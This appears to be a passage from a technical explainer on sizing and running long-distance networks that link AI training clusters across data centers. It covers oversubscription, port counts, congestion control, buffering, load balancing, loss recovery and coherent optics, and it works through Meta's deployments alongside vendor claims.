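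A switch can also attract traffic it cannot deliver, for example when it keeps announcing a destination after losing its path there. The data is then lost, a fault known as blackholing. To reduce this risk, Meta drains affected BAG planes, moving their traffic elsewhere. It also makes some route summaries conditional, because a summary that covers many destinations can hide the loss of one.

Meta encrypts the links between BAG layers with MACsec, a standard that encrypts each Ethernet frame as it leaves one device and decrypts it at the next. Someone who taps the fiber cannot read the gradients or parameters, but the data is unencrypted inside each switch, so MACsec does not stop an attacker who controls one. MACsec adds at most 32 bytes to a frame, less than 1% of the 4,096-byte packets common in RDMA over Ethernet, so it has almost no effect on how much capacity an operator needs.

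### Regional backbones for longer distances

In October 2026, Sunkad and Baldonado presented regional backbones that Meta had built for distances longer than those BAG covers. These use SRv6, in which the source encodes each packet's path in its header, according to IETF's *SRv6 for AI Backends* (2026). In ordinary routing, each router chooses the next step. The backbones run on FBOSS, the network operating system that, according to Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025), also runs switches inside its data centers. SAI, a common software interface, lets FBOSS work with chips from different manufacturers.

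*2026 OCP EMEA summit scalable ai protocol stack* (2026), a presentation on using SRv6 in AI networks, explains why it is used between sites. A data center usually has many nearly identical paths, so a switch can spread traffic across them with little need to find the best one. Regional networks are less symmetric and have scarcer capacity, and delay matters more.

Suppose two sites are connected by a 300 km fiber route and a 500 km one, with round trips of at least 3 and 5 milliseconds. Routing that always prefers the shorter path could overload it while the longer one is nearly idle. With SRv6, an operator could reserve the 300 km route for pipeline messages, which accelerators may be waiting for, and send gradients over the 500 km route, since computation can hide the extra delay.

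Other companies use SRv6 too. The same presentation lists Microsoft's Fairwater as a deployment, but the entry refers to a data center, so it isn't evidence that the link between Wisconsin and Atlanta uses SRv6. *Highlights of SRv6 at OCP Global Summit, October 2026* (2026) reports that Alibaba uses SRv6 to direct traffic between data centers.

Meta also prepares connections in advance. For its ordinary backbone, it builds two rings of fiber around a metropolitan area and connects the long-distance cables to them. Each new data center then needs only a link to the nearby rings, rather than its own cable hundreds of miles long.

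### Calculating the number of ports

An operator can calculate the size of a link from four numbers:

ports at each end = N × b / (r × p)

Here N is the number of accelerators at one site, b is the bandwidth of each, r is the oversubscription ratio and p is the speed of a port. The example's 800 gigabits per second matches current equipment, since Lee and colleagues report that Meta gives each GPU in its GB200 systems two 400-gigabit network cards.

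Meta typically oversubscribes the connection between its local networks and BAG by 4.5:1. At that ratio, the link carries about 8.9 of the 40 petabits per second that each site's accelerators can send, which takes about 11,100 ports of 800 gigabits per second at each end. The port count is each site's 50,000 accelerators divided by 4.5, because the ports and accelerators here have the same speed.

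Meta has also used other ratios. For Llama 4, Si and colleagues report 2.8:1 both between zones and between buildings, compared with 7:1 between zones in the Llama 3 network. Meta lowered the ratio to give more bandwidth to jobs that combine several kinds of parallelism. One of Meta's Non-Scheduled Fabrics connects to BAG at 4.98:1.

| Oversubscription | Where Meta used it | Example link, each way | Ports at each end | Share per accelerator |
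|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8:1 | Between zones and buildings, Llama 4 | 14.3 Pb/s | 17,857 | 286 Gb/s |
| 4.5:1 | Local networks to BAG, typical | 8.9 Pb/s | 11,111 | 178 Gb/s |
| 4.98:1 | One Non-Scheduled Fabric to BAG | 8.0 Pb/s | 10,040 | 161 Gb/s |
| 7:1 | Between zones, Llama 3 | 5.7 Pb/s | 7,143 | 114 Gb/s |

Choosing 2.8:1 instead of 4.5:1 therefore adds about 6,700 ports at each end, an increase of 61%.

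The 4.5:1 ratio applies only between the local networks and BAG. Meta says that oversubscription between BAG layers varies with regional needs and link capacity. The example assumes there is none. Because the ratios multiply, adding 2:1 oversubscription on the long link would make the total 9:1 and halve the number of long-distance ports to about 5,560.

On that assumption, Meta's 16 petabits per second would serve about 90,000 GPUs at each end, and 48 petabits per second would serve about 270,000. Both sizes are plausible for a company planning a cluster of about a million GPUs, but the real numbers depend on the ratios between BAG layers, which Meta has not published.

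Each of Meta's BAG switches has up to 432 ports running at 800 gigabits per second. In the example, each site would need 26 switches for the long-distance ports alone, and about 52 in total because the switches must have as much capacity facing the local network. At an oversubscription ratio of 2.8:1, each site would need 83.

Operators also need spare capacity. If the example link had eight equal planes and engineers drained one for maintenance, oversubscription would rise from 4.5:1 to about 5.1:1. Keeping it at 4.5:1 with one plane out of service would take about 12,700 ports at each end.

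Meta uses optical protection switches to reduce the number of spare router ports. If a fiber path fails, the switch can move the signal to another path, and the same router port keeps working. This protects against a cut cable but not a broken router. It also makes monitoring harder, because a connection can look healthy from the router after it has lost its backup path, so Meta needs separate tools to check for this.

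### How the example compares with Cisco's estimate

Cisco estimates 12,000 to 32,000 scale-across ports but does not make clear whether that covers one end or both. The example has 11,111 ports at each end, just below that range, and 22,222 in total, near the middle of it.

Cisco also assumes somewhat larger sites, with 60,000 to 70,000 GPUs each. At 4.5:1, each would need 13,300 to 15,600 ports. If Cisco's port range is for one end, it corresponds to ratios of about 2:1 to 5.4:1 for 65,000 GPUs, which includes both 2.8:1 and 4.5:1. If it covers both ends, the ratios are twice as high.

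Port speed matters just as much. Cisco sells long-distance optical modules at 400 and 800 gigabits per second, and using the slower ones would double the number of ports needed for the same capacity. Port counts from different companies are therefore hard to compare unless the companies state the speed. Even so, Meta's ratios independently lead to numbers of the same size as Cisco's.

Cisco gives a figure of 1,000 to 2,000 ports for ordinary data center interconnect (DCI). At 800 gigabits per second each, these ports would carry 0.8 to 1.6 petabits per second in total. The link in the example would then be oversubscribed by 25:1 to 50:1, but even at 0.8 petabits per second it could send the model's gradients in 20 milliseconds.

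### What the wrong size looks like in operation

An undersized link can look almost empty when its traffic is averaged over time. In the example, each of the 50,000 accelerators sends 40 MB to the other site in every step. If they all sent at full speed at once, they would finish in 0.4 milliseconds, but a link with 4.5:1 oversubscription would need 1.8 milliseconds to carry the data. When the accelerators finished sending, about 1.6 TB would still be waiting in switches or on its way to them, unless the senders had slowed down. Averaged over a 20-second step, however, the link would use less than 0.01% of its capacity.

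Koley and Singh say that conventional monitoring at 30-second intervals usually misses such bursts, so Google measures its network at intervals of less than a millisecond. An operator that sees only averages could easily blame the accelerators or the training software for delays that start on the link.

If the switches run out of memory, they drop packets and the senders must transmit them again. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) points out that operators usually give traffic between sites lower priority, to protect the exchanges inside each data center. Congestion therefore tends to affect long-distance traffic most, and the retransmissions lengthen the training step and may leave accelerators at both sites waiting. The clearest signs are training steps that vary in length and take longer when another job starts using the link.

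The operator can spread the exchange over more of the backward pass or send less data. If that is not enough, it has to add capacity or keep some jobs at one site.

More link capacity would not help an operator split individual model layers between cities, because the obstacle is delay. The Meta system that Salpekar and colleagues describe keeps each copy of a model within one zone or building, even with 2.8:1 links between buildings.

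An oversized link wastes money less visibly, and the amount may be small compared with the cost of the cluster. Moving from 4.5:1 to 2.8:1 would add about 13,500 long-distance ports across both ends, whose optical transceivers would cost $67 million at an illustrative $5,000 each. Epoch AI's figures for a 10-gigawatt project imply about $65,000 per GPU, including the data centers, so the extra transceivers would cost as much as about 1,000 GPUs. They would pay for themselves only if they made the cluster at least 1% more productive. The real threshold is higher, because the extra ports also need routers, fiber and power.

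The wider link would cut the time to send the example job's gradients only from 1.8 milliseconds to 1.1, so the operator would need other uses for the link to justify its cost.

Operators have to make this choice long before they know what they will need. In @Scale's *Networking 2026* (2026), the program of a networking conference, Ben Vallis of Meta warned that companies commit to network capacity years ahead using forecasts that are guaranteed to be wrong. Meta had already run into this problem with its ordinary backbone, where it had to bring expansion plans for 2028 forward to 2024.

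Adding capacity to an undersized network can be disruptive. Adding planes to Meta's backbone means rearranging fiber at many locations at once. Adding switches to existing planes at one site disrupts less of the network, but it creates new partial failures that engineers must plan for. An operator undecided between the two ratios could begin with 11,111 ports at each end and reserve fiber, power and rack space for another 6,746.

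## Controlling congestion and packet loss over long links

Even with 11,111 ports at each end, the example link will sometimes receive more traffic than it can carry. Switches keep the excess in memory until the memory is full, then drop packets. Inside a data center, a sender can react to congestion within microseconds. When the congestion is 100 km away, the reaction takes about a millisecond, and a port running at 800 gigabits per second sends another 100 MB in that time.

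### Why RDMA copes badly with lost packets

Most AI clusters on Ethernet use RoCEv2, a version of RDMA whose network cards expect packets in order. If a packet is lost, the sender resends it and every packet sent after it, a method called Go-Back-N. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) points out that packets arriving out of order also trigger this resending. Splitting traffic across two routes of slightly different length can therefore cause retransmissions even when every packet arrives.

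The waste grows with distance, because a longer link has more packets in flight. If p is the share of packets that go missing and W is the number in flight, the share of a connection's capacity that does useful work is roughly

1 / (1 + p × W)

At 800 gigabits per second, with 4,096-byte packets, W (the number of packets sent in one round trip) is about 244 over 1 km and 24,400 over 100 km. If one packet in 5,000 were lost, 95% of the capacity would carry useful data over 1 km, but only 17% would over 100 km.

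Whole training jobs slow down less because they spend most of each step computing. Li and colleagues simulated Meta's 100,000-GPU job with the same loss rate (0.02%) and raised the one-way delay between buildings from 50 microseconds to 1,000, equivalent to 200 km of fiber. Steps took 30% longer with data parallelism between buildings and 93% longer with pipeline parallelism, which makes accelerators wait for messages more often. Without packet loss, the extra delay lengthened steps by only 7% and 10%, respectively.

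Losses also become more common with distance. Meta's loss rate between regions is more than 20 times its rate inside a building.

### How PFC prevents losses, and why distance defeats it

Operators often try to prevent packet loss with priority flow control (PFC). Ethernet can divide traffic into eight priority classes, and PFC can pause one class while the others continue. When a queue in a switch passes a set level, the switch sends a pause message to the device at the other end of the cable. That device stops sending traffic of that class until the queue shrinks.

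A pause cannot stop data that is already on its way. On a 100 km link, the message takes half a millisecond to reach the sender, and the last data sent before it arrives takes another half millisecond to reach the switch. The switch therefore needs enough free memory, known as headroom, for a full round trip of traffic:

headroom = port speed × round-trip time

The last column below assumes a router with 64 ports, half of them on the long link.

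| Distance | Round trip | Headroom for one 800 Gb/s port | Headroom for 32 ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.1 ms | 10 MB | 320 MB |
| 100 km | 1 ms | 100 MB | 3.2 GB |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 1 GB | 32 GB |

Cisco's Chopra and Gartner write that 100 MB is nearly half of a modern switch's buffer, so the whole buffer is a little over 200 MB. Such a switch could protect only one priority class on about 20 ports at 10 km, two at 100 km and none at 1,000 km. The example link would need 1.1 TB of headroom at each end.

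PFC also causes trouble at short distances. A paused port holds up all traffic in the paused class, including packets bound for uncongested destinations. Its queue can then fill and trigger pauses farther back. *Communication-Semantic-Aware RDMA Loss Recovery for QP-scalable Hyperscale AI Training* (2026) warns that this can spread congestion across the whole network.

To control congestion over long links, Cisco and Broadcom put far more buffer memory into the routers at each end, while NVIDIA keeps buffers small and tries to stop queues from forming.

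### Deep buffers

A deep-buffer router has, alongside its routing chip, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI accelerators also use. In a white paper on its buffer design, Cisco says HBM holds over 100 times as much as the chip's own memory. A router with 200 MB on the chip would therefore have about 20 GB of HBM, enough headroom for all 32 ports at 100 km but not at 1,000 km.

The 20 GB figure is illustrative, because neither Cisco nor Broadcom has published the buffer capacity of its newest chip. Cisco (2025) lists a "large" external buffer in the data sheet for its Silicon One P200 without giving a size. *Broadcom Stretches Switching Across Datacenters With Jericho 4*, from The Next Platform, reports that the HBM in Broadcom's Jericho 4 has twice the bandwidth of its predecessor's, but that its capacity is unknown. HBM also has less bandwidth than the router as a whole,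 so it can take in the overflow from some ports but not all of the traffic at once.

The P200 handles 51.2 terabits per second, and Cisco sells it in a router with 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second. The company also uses methods other than buffering. Chopra and Gartner argue that AI traffic is predictable enough for operators to schedule most of it in advance and avoid congestion. They want deep buffers mainly for link failures, which operators can't predict. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Broadcom’s Open Ethernet Fabric*, Microsoft and Alibaba have adopted the P200, and a Microsoft executive cited its buffering as one reason.

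Broadcom makes a stronger claim for deep buffers. Hertz (2025), in *Broadcom Reveals Ethernet Fabric Router IC for Distributed AI Computing*, reports that Jericho 4 can carry RoCE traffic over more than 100 km. Its buffers absorb congestion on the long link so that PFC pauses do not spread into the data centers on either side. RoCE can recover from losses, though slowly, so Amir Sheffer of Broadcom overstates the requirement when he tells Hertz that it "must be lossless, otherwise it doesn't work." StorageReview writes that field deployments have shown the chip working beyond 100 km, but it names no operator and gives no measurements.

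Meta provides better evidence. It uses Broadcom's previous-generation Jericho 3 in the BAG switches that join its regions, and says the switches' deep buffers provide headroom for PFC. Li and colleagues report that the 100,000-GPU jobs that spanned buildings also relied on deep-buffer switches, with the usual congestion control turned off.

Meta first tried a congestion control scheme called DCQCN, then turned it off and moved congestion control into the collective library (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024). With DCQCN, the switch marks passing packets when a queue grows, the receiver reports the marks, and the sender slows down. With the library, receivers signal senders when they are ready for more data, which limits how much can pile up in the network.

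Fewer than 0.01% of packets between Meta's buildings carried a congestion mark, compared with 0.05% inside them. This shows that a very large job can run across buildings without DCQCN, but it doesn't show how much the buffers contributed, because the rare marks suggest queues seldom grew long. The buildings were also at most 17 km apart.

Li and colleagues again used simulation for longer distances. With eight times Meta's default oversubscription, turning DCQCN off made training 0.89% faster at a one-way delay of 100 microseconds and 1.52% faster at 1,000. DCQCN slowed training slightly because the feedback took too long to arrive. Only one job was using the simulated network, and whether DCQCN is on would probably matter more if several jobs competed for the same link.

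### Shallow buffers and control that accounts for distance

NVIDIA's Spectrum-XGS uses the same switches and network cards as the company's networks inside data centers. According to NVIDIA, when two devices open a connection, the network detects whether they are at the same site. The switches use this information when spreading traffic, and the network cards use it to set their sending speed. Measurements from both sites then guide further adjustments.

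Setting the rate in advance is important because feedback can arrive too late to help. At full speed, an accelerator in the example sends its gradients in 0.4 milliseconds, so it would finish before any response could return from 100 km away. A control system that waits for signs of congestion could therefore adjust only the next burst.

NVIDIA tested Spectrum-XGS by running NCCL collectives between sites 10 km apart. It reports up to 1.9 times the all-reduce bandwidth of "off-the-shelf Ethernet", with the largest gains for large messages, which are common in training.

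NVIDIA leaves out most of what a buyer would need to judge the comparison. It does not identify the other equipment or its settings, so the result may not apply to a well-configured deep-buffer router. It also does not give the number of GPUs or the link's capacity or oversubscription, and it reports no results with competing jobs or failed links, the conditions in which Cisco expects deep buffers to help.

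The test also covered only 10 km, where a port has 10 MB in flight, a tenth of the amount at 100 km. It cannot establish the "unlimited scale" that NVIDIA advertised for Spectrum-XGS at the Hot Chips conference in 2025, because feedback on longer links can take 10 or 100 times as long.

Faster collectives do not speed up training by the same factor either. Sending the example job's gradients 1.9 times as fast would save less than a millisecond in a 20-second step.

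### What each design risks

NVIDIA objects that deep buffers make delays long and unpredictable, because packets wait while a queue drains. The illustrative 20 GB buffer, if full, would take about 6 milliseconds to drain through 32 ports, or 200 milliseconds if all the data were waiting for a single port. Data-parallel training could often overlap even the longer delay with computation, but a pipeline that crosses the link many times per step could not, nor could a service that must answer users quickly.

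In SiliconANGLE's *Cisco’s 51.2T Silicon One P200 chip brings scale-across to distributed AI* (2025), Chopra replies that congestion causes the delay, not the buffer, and blames poor load balancing. This is fair, since an empty deep buffer adds no queue. His other argument is weaker. He says that AI jobs wait for the longest path through the network, so buffering affects the average transmission time and not the maximum. But a job that waits for its slowest transfer depends on the maximum, which a long queue can increase.

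In its announcement of the P200, Cisco argues that even with good congestion control, networks need deep buffers for outages that suddenly move traffic onto other links. If the remaining links are already full, each lost 800-gigabit port adds 100 MB of excess traffic per millisecond. That would fill a 200 MB buffer in 2 milliseconds and a 20 GB buffer in 200 milliseconds.

Feedback over 100 km takes about a millisecond, so a shallow buffer could avoid overflowing after the loss of one port if senders slowed down at once. If a broken cable disabled eight ports, the shallow buffer would overflow in a quarter of a millisecond, while the deep one would last 25 milliseconds. At 1,000 km, senders would react too late to prevent the shallow buffer from overflowing in either case. Cisco's objection is sound for busy links, but spare capacity would also solve the problem.

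When a fiber breaks, the packets in transit through it are lost. On a 100 km link, that is up to 50 MB per port in each direction. Even the deepest buffers cannot prevent this loss, so operators also need efficient loss recovery.

Deep buffers also cost more. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering*, which has several NVIDIA co-authors, says that chips with HBM are significantly more expensive per port and consume substantial power. Cisco says its P200 router uses about 65% less power than its predecessor, a modular router with 92 chips, but this figure doesn't show how the P200 compares with a shallow-buffer switch.

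The paper proposes a third option, called Spillway, for losses that occur at the destination. In its simulation, two sites with 32 GPUs each were connected with a one-way delay of 5 milliseconds. A 250 MB transfer from one site reached the other during a higher-priority 4 GB exchange among the GPUs there. The waiting packets overflowed the switch next to the destination, and about 91% of them were lost. Retransmission lengthened the transfer from 19.8 to 32.5 milliseconds.

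A deep-buffer router at the edge of the site may not prevent this overflow, which happens farther inside. With Spillway, the switch redirects the excess packets to a nearby server or programmable network card instead of dropping them. That device holds them until the local exchange ends, then sends a test packet. If it gets through, the device gradually releases the rest. The sender therefore does not have to resend the packets over the long link.

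Spillway shortened training steps by up to about 5% in simulation and cut transfer times by up to 40% on a hardware prototype. Operators could add Spillway without replacing their switches with deep-buffer models, but they would still need deep buffers or spare capacity for congestion at the sending end.

### How hashing overloads some paths

Some congestion occurs even when a network has enough total capacity, because switches spread traffic unevenly across its paths. The usual method for choosing paths, equal-cost multipath routing (ECMP), treats all packets with the same source and destination addresses, port numbers and protocol as one flow. A switch uses a hash function to turn these values into a seemingly random number, which determines the path. Every packet in the flow takes the same path, which keeps the packets in order.

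Assigning flows to paths at random spreads traffic evenly when there are millions of small flows, but AI training has fewer, much larger ones. If four flows are each assigned at random to one of four paths, the chance that each gets its own path is only 9%. On average, 2.7 of the four paths carry any traffic.

In the example, 50,000 accelerators share 11,111 ports, so if each accelerator sends one flow, each port carries 4.5 flows on average. If every flow chose a port at random, the busiest port would probably carry about 15. It would take 6 milliseconds to send them, compared with an average of 1.8, and the whole exchange could not finish until it was done.

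Broadcom's Jericho 4 can combine four 800-gigabit ports into one 3.2-terabit "HyperPort", so the router no longer has to choose among them. Broadcom reports up to 70% better link use. That maximum is plausible, since spreading four full-speed flows over all four ports instead of an average of 2.7 would improve use by 46%.

Splitting each transfer into more flows also helps. With 16 smaller flows per accelerator, the busiest port in the example would have only about 1.5 times the average load. Collective libraries split transfers by opening several queue pairs, the connections through which RDMA sends data. Each queue pair normally has its own source port number, which changes the hash.

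### The ScaleAcross emulation study

That method fails if two queue pairs get the same source port, because switches then treat them as one flow. *ScaleAcross* (Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to prevent this. The study, from two Indian Institutes of Technology, is separate from Meta's ScaleAcross Explorer.

They modified Soft-RoCE, a version of RoCE that runs in software. By default it hashes the queue pair's number to get h, a value from 0 to 16,383, and adds h to the start of the port range. The new method divides the range into four parts and assigns queue pairs to them in rotation:

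source port = start of range + 4,096 × (i mod 4) + (h mod 4,096)

Here, i is the queue pair's position in the list, and "mod" means the remainder after division. Queue pairs 0, 1, 2 and 3 therefore always get different source ports, even if their hashes are identical. This method requires no changes to the switches.

Inam and colleagues emulated two data centers on ordinary computers, with two upper-level and three lower-level switches in each. They delayed traffic so that a round trip between the sites took about 22 milliseconds, equivalent to 2,200 km of fiber. They measured balance with a load factor:

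load factor = (busiest link − least busy link) / average link

A lower load factor is better, and zero means that all the links carried the same amount of traffic. With 16 queue pairs, the method improved the load factor by 13.7% at a lower-level switch. At an upper-level switch, its best improvement was 9.9%, with four queue pairs. The benefit shrank as the number of queue pairs grew, because more flows spread more evenly even without the method.

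These gains are modest, and the load factor used to measure them ignores links that carry very little traffic. If a switch with two links sent everything over one of them, the load factor would be zero, the same as for perfect balance. The measure can therefore miss the worst collisions, especially with only four queue pairs.

Different source ports do not guarantee different paths, because a switch may hash two port numbers to the same link. If Soft-RoCE's hashes were random, two of 16 queue pairs would share a source port less than 1% of the time, even without the new method. The new method is useful only when the default hashes follow a pattern, and Inam and colleagues cite Meta's experience of this happening in production.

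The study also trained a model with 82 million parameters on four workers, over links that carried about 800 megabits per second. Each batch produced 312 MB of gradients and took 5 to 11 seconds with an all-reduce, compared with 9 to 18 seconds when the workers sent all gradients to a central server. Inam and colleagues did not measure how much the port method changed training time. Their links were a thousand times slower than one port in the example, so the study is better evidence about addressing than about the speed of a large cluster.

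### How Meta's library spreads its traffic

Meta has tackled the same problem at full scale in NCCLX, its modified version of NCCL. Si and colleagues found that letting network cards transfer whole messages directly from GPU memory removed wasteful copying but put too much data into the network at once. They added a method called Dynamic Queue Pair Load Balancing, which works as follows:

1. The library cuts each message into segments and numbers them.
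2. It deals the segments out to several queue pairs in turn.
3. When a queue pair reaches its limit of unacknowledged segments, the library stops giving it more until one completes. Queue pairs on less congested paths finish sooner and so carry more of the traffic.
4. The receiver accepts segments in any order but reports a message as complete only after all the earlier segments have arrived.

NCCLX sets the limits according to distance, with separate settings for GPUs in the same rack, the same zone, the same building and different buildings. Compared with delays within a rack, delays in Meta's network are about 7 times as long between racks, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings.

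A good limit on outstanding data is close to the bandwidth multiplied by the round-trip time. In the example, an accelerator's share of the link is 178 gigabits per second, so it should have about 22 MB outstanding over 100 km. Having much less outstanding would leave part of the link idle while the accelerator waited for acknowledgments, and if it had much more, the excess would wait in switch queues.

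Combined with better routing and switch settings, the method cut buildup in switch buffers to about a tenth of its level in Llama 3 training. Si and colleagues do not separate the effects of these changes, but the result supports Chopra's argument that good load balancing can keep deep buffers nearly empty. It also suggests that operators can use both designs together, since Meta uses deep buffers and also limits what its accelerators send.

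### Spraying packets over every path

Packet spraying chooses a path for each packet instead of each flow. *Congestion Control for Spraying with Congested Paths* (2025) lists Alibaba and NVIDIA's Spectrum-X among the users of spraying. Packets then arrive out of order, so network cards must be able to put each one in the right place in memory. Recent cards can do this for RDMA writes but not for every other operation, which is why NCCL mainly uses writes.

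Distance can limit how fast a network card sends data, because the card has to keep a record of every packet in flight. Li and colleagues report that NVIDIA's ConnectX-6, an older card, can track 512 packets per queue pair, or about 2 MB. With the example's one-millisecond wait for acknowledgments, each queue pair can send at most about 16 gigabits per second. An accelerator would need about 11 queue pairs to use its share of the link.

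In simulations by Li and colleagues, spraying beat ECMP at a delay of 50 microseconds but was 0.1% to 11.4% slower at 1,000 microseconds with up to four queue pairs. They therefore recommend spraying between nearby buildings and suggest that ECMP can be better between regions. This advice would change if network cards could track more packets.

### What newer transports change

Several new protocols tolerate packet loss and reordering. Meta designed MetaRoCE to work without PFC. The network card sprays packets over many paths and numbers the packets on each path separately (Meta, 2026). A gap in one path's numbering means that a packet is missing, not late, and the card resends only that packet. The card also measures delay and congestion on each path, so it can move traffic away from a bad path without stopping the connection.

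Meta and AMD tested MetaRoCE on a cluster of 64 machines. It kept about 86% of its throughput at 1% packet loss and still delivered useful bandwidth at 10%. By the formula above, a full-speed connection over 100 km using Go-Back-N would use less than 1% of its capacity for useful data at 1% loss.

The test does not show that MetaRoCE would perform as well over such a distance. Meta presents the results as progress on networks inside data centers and lists fair sharing of congested long links as future work. MetaRoCE's receivers can assign each sender a transmission rate, which clears a backlog in one or two round trips. At 100 km that takes 1 to 2 milliseconds, longer than the example's 0.4-millisecond burst.

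Ultra Ethernet, an open standard from a group of network companies, takes a similar approach. Version 1.0 cites *REPS* (2024), a spraying method that adapts to congestion and failures, as a reference design. IEEE ComSoc describes a related feature, packet trimming, in which a congested switch removes a packet's contents but forwards its header. The receiver can then detect the loss immediately instead of waiting for a timeout. Resending the data still requires a round trip, so recovery over a 100 km link takes at least a millisecond.

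*The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (2026) presents another open specification with spraying and selective retransmission. MRC takes its congestion control from Ultra Ethernet. AMD's *Next Gen Networking Transport for Large Scale AI Training* explains that this congestion control adjusts the amount of data in flight to the round-trip time. This is useful in a network that mixes short and long links. But Inam and colleagues describe Ultra Ethernet as mainly a technology for short and medium distances, and neither specification removes the feedback delay.

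*MatchRDMA* (2026) shortens the feedback loop by splitting the long route into segments and matching the sending rates between them, so that not every signal has to travel the full distance.

Another option is to avoid retransmission. Li and colleagues suggest considering erasure coding for links longer than about 20 km. The sender adds a few extra packets, calculated from the others, and the receiver uses them to reconstruct missing ones. With two extra packets for every 100, the receiver could recover any two lost from the group. This would add 2%, or 40 GB, to the 2 TB that each site in the example sends per step, and take less than 0.04 milliseconds of the link's time, while a retransmission would take at least a millisecond. Erasure coding suits scattered losses, but two extra packets would not help in a collision like the one in the Spillway simulation, where 91 of every 100 packets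 were lost.

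## Choosing the optics and fiber

Each of the example link's 11,111 ports needs an optical module that can send 800 gigabits per second through 100 km of fiber. At that distance, the module must use coherent optics, which encode data in the phase, amplitude and polarization of light. Cheaper modules vary only the brightness and, at this speed, reach about 10 km at most.

### Why copper and simple optics give out

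Copper absorbs more of an electrical signal as the signal's frequency rises, and at the speeds of current accelerators a copper cable works for about 3 meters. Glass absorbs far less. Standard fiber loses about 0.2 decibels per kilometer at the wavelengths that long links use, which leaves 1% of the light after 100 km, and an amplifier can make up that loss.

It cannot undo the blurring of the signal. Each pulse contains a narrow range of wavelengths, and some travel through glass slightly faster than others, an effect known as chromatic dispersion. The pulse therefore spreads out:

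spread = D × range of wavelengths × distance

The dispersion coefficient D is about 17 picoseconds per nanometer per kilometer. A current 800-gigabit coherent module sends 118 billion symbols per second, so each symbol lasts 8.5 picoseconds, and the signal spans about 0.95 nanometers of wavelength. After 1 km, a symbol has spread by about 16 picoseconds, nearly twice its original duration. After 100 km, it overlaps about 190 others.

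The optics inside a data center mostly use PAM4, which sends two bits per symbol as one of four brightness levels. The receiver measures only brightness, so it lacks the phase information needed to separate the overlapping pulses. Manufacturers can avoid most of the spreading by using light near 1,310 nanometers (the O-band), where D is close to zero. But fiber absorbs more light at that wavelength, so only about 0.03% would remain after 100 km, and the usual amplifiers do not work there.

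### How coherent modulation works

A coherent receiver has its own laser, tuned to almost the same frequency as the sender's. It mixes this laser's light with the incoming light, and the interference reveals the incoming light's amplitude and phase.

The common format, 16QAM, uses 16 combinations of amplitude and phase, enough for four bits. The module sends a separate stream on each of the light's two polarizations, so every symbol carries eight bits, four times as many as PAM4. Cisco (2026) gives the symbol rates for three generations of a standard called ZR, and multiplying by eight gives the raw data rate:

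| Standard | Symbols per second | Raw rate | Useful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400ZR | 60 billion | 480 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s |
| 800ZR | 118 billion | 944 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s |
| 1600ZR | 240 billion | 1,920 Gb/s | 1,600 Gb/s |

Error correction accounts for most of the difference between the last two columns. Each generation sends symbols about twice as fast as the one before, with the same number of bits per symbol, so it needs much faster components. *Coherent Optics* (Berger, 2026), a set of Marvell slides, lists modulators that work above 110 gigahertz and amplifiers that work above 145 gigahertz for the 1.6-terabit generation.

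### What the signal processor corrects

A digital signal processor (DSP) in the receiving module then recovers the data, roughly in this order:

1. It reverses the chromatic dispersion by delaying the faster frequencies until the slower ones catch up.
2. It separates the two polarizations. They rotate and drift apart in time as the cable warms, cools or vibrates, so the processor has to keep adjusting.
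3. It removes the small, changing differences in frequency and phase between the two lasers.
4. It uses the extra bits to find and correct the remaining errors.

Operators can monitor much of this. Juniper says the readings from its 400ZR module include dispersion, the delay between polarizations, the frequency offset between the lasers, and the error rate.

The processor cannot remove random noise. Every amplifier adds some, and a signal on a 1,000 km route with an amplifier every 100 km passes through nine of them before it reaches the far end. To go farther, a module can use fewer combinations of amplitude and phase, which are easier to tell apart but carry fewer bits. Juniper lists a nominal reach for its 800-gigabit modules of 450 km at full speed, 900 km at 600 gigabits per second and 1,800 km at 400.

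Other suppliers advertise longer reach. Cisco, for example, claims over 1,000 km at 800 gigabits per second, though according to its data sheet the actual reach depends on the fiber and the amplifiers. An operator with a 700 km route should test these modules on its own fiber before relying on full speed.

### Counting the fiber pairs

Modules tuned to different wavelengths can share a fiber, a method called dense wavelength-division multiplexing (DWDM). Links normally use fibers in pairs, one for each direction.

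The number of wavelengths per fiber pair depends on how much spectrum each one occupies. Long links mainly use the C-band, where fiber loses the least light and standard amplifiers work. Juniper's 400ZR module can tune from 191.3 to 196.1 terahertz, a range of 4.8 terahertz. Acacia (2023), Cisco's optics business, puts the channel spacing for 800ZR at 150 gigahertz.

4,800 GHz / 150 GHz = 32 wavelengths per fiber pair

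The spacing is reasonable, since a signal with 118 billion symbols per second occupies a little over 118 gigahertz and needs a gap on either side. At that spacing, a fiber pair can carry 25.6 terabits per second each way, and 11,111 wavelengths need 348 pairs.

The L-band, a range of slightly longer wavelengths next to the C-band, offers about the same amount of spectrum as the C-band. Acacia reports that demand for scale-across links is speeding up L-band adoption, because operators need capacity for these links in addition to what their ordinary links between data centers use.

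| Choice for the example's 8.9 Pb/s | Wavelengths per pair | Fiber pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 800 Gb/s modules, C-band | 32 | 348 |
| 800 Gb/s modules, C-band and L-band | 64 | 174 |
| 1.6 Tb/s modules, C-band | 16 | 348 |
| 800 Gb/s modules slowed to 400 Gb/s, C-band | 32 | 695 |

Faster modules do not reduce the fiber count. Acacia lists a channel spacing of 300 gigahertz for 1600ZR, so each wavelength carries twice as much data as with 800ZR but takes up twice the spectrum. The last row assumes that a slowed module keeps the same symbol rate but puts half as many bits in each symbol.

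The number of fiber pairs depends on how much oversubscription the operator accepts, not on the example model's gradients, which at 1.2 terabits per second would fit on two wavelengths. With oversubscription of 2.8:1 rather than 4.5:1, the operator would need 559 pairs in the C-band.

### Matching the module to the distance

| Optics | Reach | Speed per module | Power per module |
|---|---|---|---|
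| Short-reach (PAM4) | Usually up to 2 km | 800 Gb/s or 1.6 Tb/s | Typically about 15 W at 800 Gb/s |
| Coherent-lite | 2 to 20 km | 1.6 Tb/s | Between short-reach and ZR |
| ZR | Up to 120 km | 400 Gb/s to 1.6 Tb/s | Up to 20 W at 400 Gb/s, about 28 W at 800 Gb/s |
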